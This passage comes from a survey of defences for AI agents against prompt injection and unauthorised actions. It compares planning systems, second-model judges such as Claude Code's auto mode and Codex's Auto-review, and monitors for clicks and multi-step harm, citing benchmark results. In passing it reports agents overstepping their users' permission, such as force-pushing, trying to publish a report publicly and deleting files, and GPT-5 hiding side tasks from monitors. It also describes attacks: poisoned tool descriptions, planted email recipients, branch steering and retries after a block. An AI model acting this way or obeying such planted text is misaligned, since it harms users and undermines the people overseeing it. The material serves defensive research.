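Hiding the stored values reduced performance only slightly. When the agent had stored what a later request needed, the later plan retrieved it about 95% of the time without label checks and 90% with them. The label checks reduced performance far more, mostly because they rejected plans that used a tool's output in a call requiring trusted input. The attack figures are weaker evidence about memory, since the researchers note that AgentDojo's attacks barely test instructions that take effect only during a later request. Also, two of the successes in the last row were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan.

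### Poisoned tool descriptions

Planners normally read the descriptions of their tools before they plan. A description written by an outside supplier can contain a planted instruction, and fixing the plan early doesn't help because the planner has already read it. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backup tool whose description includes an instruction to email the user's account details to an outside address before any bank transfer. The planner may add that email to its plan even if it never uses the backup tool.

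SPA has an optional mode that hides these descriptions from the planner. A model infers from the user's request which tools the task should need, the planner writes a plan for those imagined tools, and the system then looks for installed tools that match. About three-quarters of the runs failed at the matching step. On the original AgentDojo tasks, completion fell from 53.0% to 14.1% even with the label checks off.

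Tool-Guard, a system by Shi, Wang and colleagues, lets the planner read the descriptions but separates the tools when one seems to be influencing another. They call this isolated planning.

1. The planner proposes a call.
2. One model-based check asks whether the call fits the user's request and the actions approved so far. A second asks whether its arguments came from the request or from earlier tool results. Neither check sees the tool descriptions.
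3. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the tool it would have used into a separate group.
4. The planner then plans once for each group, seeing only that group's descriptions, and Tool-Guard checks the new proposal.

In the bank example, Tool-Guard would separate the email tool from the backup tool's description, but the assistant could still use the email tool to send an email the user wanted. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate fell from 10.3% to zero, and attacks adapted to the checks succeeded at most 2.1% of the time. Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took 3.7 times as long.

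In a separate test with GPT-4o, the checks alone stopped as many attacks as the full system, but they reduced task completion without attacks to 55.7%, compared with 72.2% for the full system. Separating the tools therefore recovers useful work that the checks would otherwise prevent. Tool-Guard chooses each call after seeing earlier results and relies on a model's judgement to approve it, so it doesn't offer the guarantee of a fixed plan.

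### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The main objection to a fixed plan is that an agent often learns what to do from the data. Suppose the notes say that Carla must approve the budget before Bob gets it. An ordinary assistant could read this and write to Carla first, but a program written from Ana's request has no such step and would send Bob the file without Carla's approval.

Most of CaMeL's failed tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests failed because the need for another action became clear only after a tool returned its result, when the program could no longer change. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the dates requested and returned data for different ones, and the lead agent's program continued as though nothing was wrong. The researchers also had to add a full description of what each tool returns, because the privileged model must know the format of a result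 beforehand to write code that handles it.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls a static plan brittle for these reasons and recommends letting the agent revise it. The agent could then complete many of the failed tasks, but a planner that reads the notes to revise its plan also reads the planted line. TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), has the same exposure because its agent reads results as it goes. A type checker examines the code the agent writes. On AgentDojo, TACIT completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack but one, in which the agent only quoted a hotel review that mentioned the attacker's hotel. Without a fixed plan, TACIT depends entirely on its type checker and policies.

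The planner can also prepare for several outcomes in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests this on what looks like the hardest case, an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking. The privileged model has no access to the screen. It writes a program that repeatedly queries an isolated model about what is there, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and includes a branch for each likely answer. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

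The branches made a large difference. On 60 desktop tasks, a version with a generic prompt solved 11 within three attempts, while the version with systematic checks and branches solved 35. The paper's headline figure, that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, comes from 109 tasks. The agent solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 on the first. Five attempts help only if something can identify the successful one, and failed attempts on a real computer may leave unwanted changes.

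Planning once used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES, which consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many. But a plan with more branches also gives an attacker more paths to exploit. Foerster and colleagues showed that false elements on a web page could steer the agent into a harmful branch already in the plan, and the cross-checks they tried did not reliably prevent this.

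Branches don't help when the untrusted data contains the task's instructions. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. With the argument checks off, CaMeL's privileged model sometimes wrote a program that read the instructions and had a case for every available tool. The program never changed, but the file's contents could make it call any tool. Two of the five successful attacks in Garby and colleagues' runs worked this way.

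Their own agent, Randori, handles such tasks by letting the plan mark a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs without attacks, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers reported a successful attack of the same kind, which they said their system was not meant to stop. When Randori was not allowed to mark the file as trusted, it blocked the attack, but it also could not have paid a genuine bill from the file.

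## Can a second model judge tool calls without the agent's explanations?

Labels and fixed plans stop many calls that Ana would have approved, because their rules can't account for whether it makes sense to send Bob a file named in the notes. A second language model can try to judge this by reading Ana's request and the assistant's proposed action before each call runs, then deciding whether the request covers the action. The assistant can still change its plan as it learns more.

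Two widely used coding agents now have a second model review actions that used to require the user's approval. Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code on March 24, 2026, and has since made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. The two products show the second model different evidence.

### What each judge receives

Auto mode doesn't send every call to its judge, which Anthropic calls the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user's permission rules apply first, except for very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python program. After that, reading files and editing files in the working folder need no review, with a few exceptions. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.

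Auto-review judges fewer calls because Codex already works in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer checks requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, for example to change a file outside the permitted folders or visit a new website. It also reviews calls to connected apps that require approval.

| Evidence | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Shown | Shown |
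| Agent's visible messages | Removed | Shown |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Removed | Removed |
| Tool calls | Shown, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones shown |
| Tool results | Removed | Relevant ones shown |
| Other information | Project instructions and some facts about the code repository | Read-only checks that the reviewer can run itself, but rarely does |

The auto mode column describes the checks that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now run the check instead.

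Suppose Ana's assistant asked to email the budget to the stranger, and each judge reviewed the call. Auto mode's classifier would receive Ana's request and the call, which contains an address she never mentioned. Without the notes, the classifier couldn't be influenced by the planted line, but it also couldn't check whether Bob had really given a new address there. Auto-review's reviewer could read the notes. It might recognize that the address came from a suspicious line, or it might accept the line as genuine.

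### Why Anthropic removes the agent's words

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company removes the agent's messages from the judge's input because an agent can use them to argue for a bad action, for instance by writing that the user implicitly approved it earlier. A judge that read those messages would have to resist arguments like Claude Mythos 5's claim that a real software maintainer was a simulated character.

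The classifier's input leaves out tool results because hostile text enters through them. Anthropic argues that the classifier seldom needs them. For example, if a file contains an instruction to post a project's passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to do so, the call is wrong whatever prompted it.

However, the classifier can't trace where a value came from. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster and chose the job with the most similar name. A classifier that receives only the call can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injection.

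When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. Leaving out the user's messages as well as the agent's messages and tool results produced the fewest misses, but the classifier blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gave no figures for this comparison.

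The result seems to conflict with METR's finding that monitors caught far more of GPT-5's secret side tasks when they could read its reasoning, probably because the two tests involved different types of misbehaviour. METR's agents were hiding their side tasks, and their reasoning revealed them. The agents in Anthropic's test were trying to help, so their messages mostly contained sincere reasons for going ahead. Anthropic considers the two checks complementary because a reasoning monitor may catch a bad intention behind a harmless-looking call, and the classifier may catch a harmful call whose purpose the agent has concealed.

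### Two stages and their errors

The classifier works in two stages so that it doesn't have to reason at length about every command.

1. The first stage gives a one-word verdict. Its prompt tells it to block when in doubt.
2. If the first stage blocks the call, the second examines the same evidence and reasons in writing before it decides. Only the last instruction in the prompt is different, so the system can reuse most of the first stage's processing.

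The prompt tells the classifier to judge what a command would do rather than how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should assess the script. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside. The classifier then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action.

Anthropic tested the system in March on three sets of actions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. Sonnet 5 has since replaced it as the default.

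| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls by staff | Missed, 52 real overreaches | Missed, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it releases some harmful calls that the first stage had caught. It can't catch harmful calls that the first stage missed, because it never receives them.

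The 17% figure is the most informative because those 52 actions were real attempts by Claude to do more than its user had allowed. With so few cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

### Mistakes about consent

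In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one example, the user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent tried to force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. In other misses, the user had approved a similar action once, and the classifier counted this as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to correct these errors by rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

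According to the current documentation, users must give more specific permission. Telling Claude "you can force-push" does not lift the block, because the user must also name the branch. The permission covers one action unless the user says it is standing. Users can also set limits in the conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier looks for these limits in the conversation at every check, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything the user needs to be certain about.

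Researchers outside Anthropic found many more misses when they deliberately made the user's permission unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 such scenarios in software operations, and it let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. The classifier was only part of the problem, because auto mode allowed edits to project files without review, and these made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. Anthropic had assumed people could inspect and reverse such edits later. The 81% therefore measures how the whole product handled hard cases shortly after its release, and is weak evidence about ordinary use.

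A judge can learn to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones, but some models do this much better than others. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guard models on operations that are authorised in some cases but not in others. It reports that, of three models, one judged both cases correctly in 23 of 24 pairs, another in 20 and the third in only 4.

A classifier can also allow a call too readily when the user clearly asks for it. *Ajar* (2026) made an agent propose particular calls and recorded auto mode's verdicts. When the instruction to make a call was in the system prompt, auto mode allowed some calls and denied others. When the instruction was in the user's message, it allowed every call tested. That is reasonable if the user wrote the message, but it means that the classifier's protection depends on keeping everyone else's text out of the user's message.

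### Sub-agents, warnings and repeated attempts

Delegation can put someone else's text there. When Claude Code gives part of a job to a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task the main agent sets looks authorised. A similar confusion let a planted instruction pass from one CaMeL agent to another. Auto mode therefore checks delegated work at three points:

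- Before the sub-agent starts, the classifier compares its task with what the real user asked for, and can block it.
- While the sub-agent works, its calls go through the same review as the main agent's.
- When it finishes, the classifier reviews what it did and what it reports. If something looks wrong, the main agent still receives the report, but with a security warning at the top.

The last check matters because the sub-agent may have read a planted instruction after the first check approved its task. A warning can't undo what the sub-agent has already done, though it may stop the main agent from acting on a corrupted report.

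Auto mode also screens tool results before the main agent reads them. If a separate probe detects text that resembles an injection, it adds a warning for the agent to be suspicious and keep to the user's request. The text itself stays, so Ana's assistant would still learn which file Bob wanted. An attack then has to get past the probe, mislead the agent and produce a call that the classifier classifies as authorised. However, these barriers can share a weakness. The probe might not flag a polite note that Bob has changed his address, and the email that follows might look like exactly what Ana asked for.

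When the classifier blocks a call, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. This makes false alarms less disruptive, since the agent can usually continue, but it also gives a hijacked agent another try. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why the number of attempts needs a limit.

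After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. With no user available, an early version ended the run, but the current version refuses the call and lets Claude keep working. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A Codex user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still judges the retry, and can see the user's approval when it does.

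### Auto-review's results

Most agent actions don't reach OpenAI's reviewer because they stay within the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review assessed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, Codex would have stopped 720 times.

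On a larger sample of requests to leave the sandbox, the reviewer approved 99.1%. OpenAI compared its decisions with requests that users had approved, but users approve nearly everything, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%.

For harmful actions, Trębacz and colleagues report recall, the share that the reviewer denied. The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting.

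| Test | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overreaches | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injections that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| All prompt-injection categories, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% | 9.8% |

OpenAI's headline figure for injection is 99.3%, and the lower one, 90.2%, appears in a footnote. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They may be right, but 90.2% is the better figure for injection as a whole. None of these numbers shows whether Auto-review is better than auto mode, because Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate comes from invented overreaches and auto mode's 17% comes from real ones.

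Both companies designed these systems partly for users who would otherwise turn off approval. In July 2026, after reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said in a statement quoted by Willison that this happened most often when the model had full access and both the sandbox and Auto-review were off. The statement doesn't establish that Auto-review would have caught the deletions, but it does show that some users run the model without either protection.

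### People and the classifier on the same commands

In the August study, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command. Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). Its block rate did not fall in longer sessions, although the testers' refusal rate did.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

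Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People who review every command carefully would do much better than these testers. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for them, and it still recommends human review of important changes to live systems.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the controlled study, and these were sessions where people's own files were at stake. But the evidence is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two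 modes for different work.

Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, which rested partly on a commissioned test by Trajectory Labs in which no attack succeeded.

### Giving the judge facts

A second model can't judge some calls from the request and the command alone, because the same command may upload code to a private project or a public one. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

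Anthropic now has ordinary software supply such facts. Before code leaves the computer, the software checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unfinished work, it runs `git status` to check for changes that the user hasn't yet saved to the project's history, and shows the classifier whether there are any. The agent can't influence these facts by describing them favourably. Yu and colleagues followed the same principle in NOMOS, which ignores the agent's account of what has happened.

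The additions came out of a two-week trial with Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic made the changes, Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier caught about half of the ones it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

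When a fact is missing, the classifier can require the agent to state it. For example, if a command deletes the folder a variable refers to, and the variable's value isn't in the evidence, the classifier blocks the command until Claude writes out the full path or the user names it. Developers can also attach notes to a tool's result for the classifier to read. A note identifying a computing job's owner would help in the "cancel my job" example, and a note containing Bob's entry in Ana's address book would help in hers.

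Another option is to let the command run in a way the system can reverse. In the experiments in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the system rolls back a blocked command and gives the agent the reason. This works better for file changes than for emails, which can't be reliably recalled.

### Does the call follow from the request?

The commercial judges look mainly for danger and then for permission. Researchers have also tried to test directly whether a call serves the user's task, which could catch a harmful call that doesn't look dangerous. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, did this with a language model that scores how much each proposed step contributes to what the user asked for. If the user's request contains tasks t₁ to tₙ, the total score for a step e is

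C(e) = c(e, t₁) + … + c(e, tₙ)

where each c is between 0 and 1. Checking which rooms are free gets a high score if the user wants to book a meeting room, although it books nothing. Task Shield rejects a step whose total is zero, tells the agent why and lets it reconsider. It applies the same test to instructions in tool results, and attaches a warning to those that don't fit the task.

With GPT-4o as both agent and judge, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 47.69% to 2.07%. Under attack, the agent completed 69.79% of its tasks, up from 50.08%, because it spent less effort on the attacker's goals. Without attacks, completion rose slightly, from 69.07% to 73.20%. These results are for an old model against fixed attacks, and Jia, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defence may do better. The zero threshold is also lenient, since an email to "Bob's new address" seems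 to contribute to Ana's request even if the address is false.

#### Asking the agent again

*AttriGuard* replaces the judge's opinion about relevance with an experiment. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, ask whether the agent would still propose a call if the text it had read lost its power to give orders. For a call c, they define the influence of that text as

influence = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

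Here p is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original tool results, and p₀ is the probability after reading a version that keeps the information but removes the commands. If the planted line raises the chance of an email to the stranger from 2% to 80%, the influence is log 40, or about 3.7. If Ana's request already calls for the email, the two probabilities should be close and the influence near zero.

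Companies that sell access to models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard tests a single case instead.

1. The agent reads the original tool results and proposes a call.
2. Another model rewrites the results. It turns structured data into plain sentences, and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it. A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
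3. The agent chooses again from the rewritten results. Its earlier actions stay the same, so that the two versions don't drift apart for unrelated reasons.
4. If the second answer includes the same call, the original call runs. If it uses the same tool with different arguments, a judge decides whether the difference matters. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks the call.

The agent still works from the original text, which preserves details that rewriting might lose. When He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini work only from the rewritten results, it completed 61.76% of tasks without attacks, down from 70.59%.

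No fixed attack on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard with any of four models. Without attacks, the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent completed 67.39% of tasks with AttriGuard, 57.61% with no defence and 38.04% with CaMeL. With Llama 3.3, AttriGuard reduced completion from 59.78% to 54.35%. In the timing tests, a task took about three times as long with AttriGuard as with no defence (32 seconds instead of 11 with Gemini), while CaMeL took 165 seconds.

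He and colleagues then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and let it revise its text up to 200 times for each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.56% of cases with Gemini and 9.84% with Llama. Three other defences that had stopped at least 95% of the fixed attacks on Gemini failed against the automated attacker in 30% to 82% of cases. The comparison is strong evidence for judging the action instead of the text.

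In every case AttriGuard missed, the attacker's goal could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task. The researchers had already left out 62 of 944 test cases, mostly because the user had explicitly let outside text decide the action, as in a request to carry out a to-do list. Ana's request is close to those excluded cases. If the planted line is an order to email a stranger, the rewriting should make it no longer read as an order. If the line is a statement that Bob has a new address, the rewriting will keep that information, and the agent will probably propose the same email again.

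#### A judge that never reads the notes

AgentVisor is closer to auto mode. Its judge receives the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier calls and their outcomes, but no raw text from outside. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, divide the judgement into three checks:

- Suitability asks whether an assistant with this role may use the tool at all.
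- Taint asks whether the purpose of the call fits the user's request and the work so far. Despite the name, it doesn't track labels on data.
- Integrity asks whether the arguments, such as the recipient of an email, match what the user specified or earlier steps established.

Ana needs the integrity check. Her assistant is supposed to send an email, so the call's purpose is right and only the recipient is wrong. If the assistant had looked Bob up in her contacts earlier, the record could contain his real address to compare against.

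With GPT-4o as the agent and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the strongest attack on AgentDojo succeeded 0.69% of the time, compared with 45.14% without a defence. Ying and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 0.65%, and an average drop of 1.45 percentage points in task completion when there is no attack. Removing the taint check raised attack success to 13.33%, and removing the integrity check raised it to 8.89%. Benign tasks took about 1.4 times as long with the defence as without it.

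Much of AgentVisor's usefulness comes from letting the agent try again after a refusal. The judge sends back the reason, the limits on what the agent may do and a reminder of the user's goal, and the agent proposes a new call. In one test under attack, the agent completed 66.67% of its tasks with this step and 13.33% when the system only blocked calls. But AgentVisor runs the corrected call without checking it again. The experiments suggest that the agent usually corrects itself, but a second check is supposed to guard against an agent that has been hijacked. Claude Code and Codex both review the new attempt.

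### Judgement without a guarantee

All of these systems depend on how a model interprets a situation, and nobody can list in advance the situations it will misread. When auto mode came out, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) objected that AI-based protections against prompt injection are inherently non-deterministic. Willison preferred a sandbox that restricts access to files and network connections with fixed rules. Anderson's argument for a small reference monitor applies here too, since a good test score can't show that a judge will be right about the next call.

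Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI likewise write that Auto-review gives up determinism so that it can weigh circumstances, and that they don't expect such systems to become "a source of deterministic guarantees". Human and automated testers both found cases where they could mislead the reviewer into approving a command that the user hadn't approved. OpenAI was working on those cases but did not suggest that fixing them would provide such a guarantee.

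OpenAI also warns against relying on Auto-review to stop a model with hidden goals. Such a model could do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions, or make a request that seems harmless. OpenAI recommends other monitoring for this, including monitoring of the agent's reasoning.

A badly chosen fixed rule would also fail Ana, and rules that are certain to block the email to the stranger often block the one to Bob as well. A judge is most useful for the calls that such rules can't sort. Ana's company could use code to block all email to outside addresses, then have a judge decide whether it makes sense to send Bob the budget. If the judge wrongly approves the email, the budget goes to a colleague who shouldn't have it, but not to the stranger.

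## When does a tool call hide the harm it does?

Policies, labels and judges mostly act when a tool call is about to run. Sometimes there is no harmful call, because the harm is in what the assistant tells its user. In other cases there is a harmful call, but it looks like useful work or reveals too little about what it will do.

### Harm in the answer

Suppose Ana asks only for a meeting summary. A planted line in the notes claims that Carla has approved the budget, the assistant repeats the claim, and Ana sends the budget to a client herself. The assistant's only tool call was to read the notes, as Ana had asked.

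CaMeL's developers exclude attacks like this from their guarantee, and Shi and colleagues exclude them from Progent's. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default. When they rechecked the attacks AgentDojo had scored as successes, they excluded those that only altered text.

FIDES attaches a label to the reply, and an operator could check it before Ana sees the answer. A strict check would be useless here because any summary of untrusted notes is itself untrusted, so the check would block every summary. Showing Ana the label makes more sense. She would learn that the claim about Carla came from a document she can't vouch for, and could ask Carla. But Costa and colleagues measured attacks and completed tasks, so their results don't show whether people act on such labels.

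Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose reviewing the agent's answer itself. In their example, a PDF contains an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. An agent that summarises the PDF may repeat the instruction to its user, who may then follow it. Their audit would scan every answer for such commands, suspicious links and contradictions with the task. Their evidence is that language models detect contradictions and malicious phrasing with over 90% accuracy on a general language benchmark, which doesn't test the audit on agents. Like a filter on the notes, the audit might catch a stray command, but it couldn't detect that the claim about Carla is false without a record of her approvals.

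### Bad work within the rules

A policy may permit several actions, one of which is bad for the user. If Ana lets her assistant book any of three approved caterers, a fake review could lead it to the worst one, and the booking would still satisfy the policy. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats this as a problem of "judgment integrity", separate from following the right instructions and sending data to the right places. One of its examples is an agent that evaluates a submitted paper.

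The assistant's written reasoning may show that the review determined its choice, but an honest comparison of caterers would probably mention reviews too. Ana could instead ask for a shortlist and choose the caterer herself. Claude Code's users were far more likely to reject a plan than a permission prompt, which suggests she would look at the shortlist carefully.

A permitted message can also contain something it shouldn't. Say Ana asks the assistant to write Bob a short note about the budget, and the note hints at a colleague's salary. A search for the exact figure would miss a paraphrase. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that tracks which protected records the agent has read. Before a message goes out, a separate model receives the relevant records and the proposed text, and checks whether the text contains information from the records. If one of those records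 is an email from a stranger, though, the separate model also receives any instructions planted in it.

File edits are harder to judge from the call alone. Suppose Ana asks for a new budget formula, and the assistant writes one that leaves out a department. Neither auto mode nor Codex's Auto-review checks most edits in the working folder, so someone has to inspect the result later.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch defects in a coding agent's work. In the study, 36 people used the agent to complete Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and could run their own tests, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

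People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed one, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Seeing an obvious failure may have made participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects on tasks that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the defects were ordinary mistakes in short functions, but the results still count against relying on later inspection. Ana would do better to test the new formula on a case where she already knows the total than to read it and see whether it looks right.

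### Commands, scripts and clicks

An email call at least names the recipient and the file. Other calls contain much less.

| What the assistant asks to do | What the call shows | What a checker also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Send Bob the budget with an email tool | The recipient and the file | Whether Ana wants Bob to have that file |
| Run a shell command | The program and its options | The current folder, the values of any variables, and what the command will change |
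| Run a script | Often only the script's name | The script's contents, the data it uses and the other programs it starts |
| Click at a point on the screen | Two coordinates | What is at that point now, and what clicking on it does |

A checker can read a script before it runs, but may not be able to predict what the script will do with data it hasn't loaded yet. A sandbox limits the script's effects whether or not the checker predicts them. Rules that look only at how a command begins are little help. Claude Code users, for example, allowed any Python program. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among Codex users at OpenAI, including one that always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with safeguards turned off.

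Clicks are even harder to monitor. Foerster and colleagues point out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at those coordinates. The screen can also change after the agent has looked at it. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes a guard that compares the current layout with the last screenshot immediately before a click. If the layout has changed, the guard blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. This prevents accidents, but a hijacked agent could still click a harmful button on purpose.

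*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends Hardy's idea to agents that misread the screen and so use their permissions on the wrong thing. Its checker separately compares a small image of the click's target and the agent's written reasoning with examples of permitted and forbidden actions. On 1,040 simulated clicks in professional software, three-quarters of them wrong, the checker missed 12.6% of the wrong clicks and blocked 11.2% of the correct ones. It took about 14 milliseconds per click.

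The image did not help distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one when both used the same button. In 20 scenarios with neutral buttons such as "Send", the image check missed every dangerous click, while the reasoning check caught them all without a false alarm. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a monitor that received only low-level screen actions judged a covert file transfer harmless but identified it as malicious when it also had the agent's reasoning.

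These results are good evidence that reasoning can explain an otherwise meaningless click, but much weaker evidence about hijacking. The dangerous reasoning in Liu and colleagues' scenarios was explicit, such as a statement about sending stolen keys, and a deceived assistant wouldn't write anything like that. The checker also ignores what the agent types, so it wouldn't examine the address in the email.

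#### Checking what the click sends

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, which uses a version of ceLLMate, the system that checks a browser's messages to websites instead of its clicks. Before the agent sees any untrusted page, a planner writes a branching plan like the ones Foerster and colleagues tested. For each branch, the planner also specifies the allowed sites, operations and values, and a proxy checks every web request against those limits.

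If Ana's assistant used a webmail site, the proxy could compare the recipient in the request with Bob's address, wherever the "Send" button was on the page. For this check, COBRA needs an approved description of the site that identifies which request sends an email and which field contains the recipient. Without one, COBRA can restrict only which sites the agent contacts.

Zingrillo and colleagues tested 19 attacks that tried to make an agent send a forbidden web request. With a list of allowed sites, COBRA blocked the five attacks that went to a different site, but all 14 on the same site succeeded. With descriptions of the sites' operations, it blocked all 19 and still let the agent finish every legitimate task. Few websites publish such descriptions, so the researchers built a crawler to write them. Its unedited descriptions included every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks.

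An agent that plans without seeing the screen also completes fewer tasks. On 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, an ordinary agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0%, while COBRA with the same model in both roles completed 38.8%.

Even a full description of the request can leave out the harm. Two comments posted to the same address may differ only in whether they are offensive. A shop's checkout request may list the items but not the price on the screen, so the proxy can't enforce a spending limit. In 13 of 1,223 attacks on outside tools, the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one, but the tool's server did something different with it. If Ana's assistant used a desktop mail program instead of a website, the email might not pass through COBRA's proxy.

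### Harm that builds up over several steps

Some tool calls do harm only in combination. Suppose Ana's assistant opens the payroll to check a total, copies the salaries into the budget, and sends the budget to Bob the next day. Ana might approve each step if she saw it by itself.

*NEXUS* (2026) tests whether a monitor does better with a memory of the session. In one of its 120 test sessions, an agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it, and then sends the contents to an outside address. When the monitor judged each turn separately, it allowed the last call, which looked like a plain network request. With session memory, it kept a list of the sensitive items the agent had seen, and it flagged the call. Across the benchmark, adding memory raised the share of critical turns the monitor caught from none to all.

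A perfect score is probably partly due to the monitor's rules matching the patterns in its own benchmark. The rule for this example is also similar to the ban on sending email after reading a secret file, so it would flag much ordinary work unless it also checked the recipient.

Independent tests are scarce. *ChainWatch* (2026), published the same month as *NEXUS*, reports that no existing benchmark has labelled records of harmless-looking calls that build towards an attack. It therefore works through examples by hand, using made-up values for what its detector would measure. In one example, an agent checks a balance, lists the payees, adds a new one and transfers money. Paying a new supplier could involve the same four calls, and without a test on real work nobody knows how often the detector would block such a payment.

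The monitor must also remember far enough back. In an example from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the first evidence of harm appears in message 25 and the harmful call comes in message 68. A monitor that kept only the latest 20 messages would have lost the early evidence by then.

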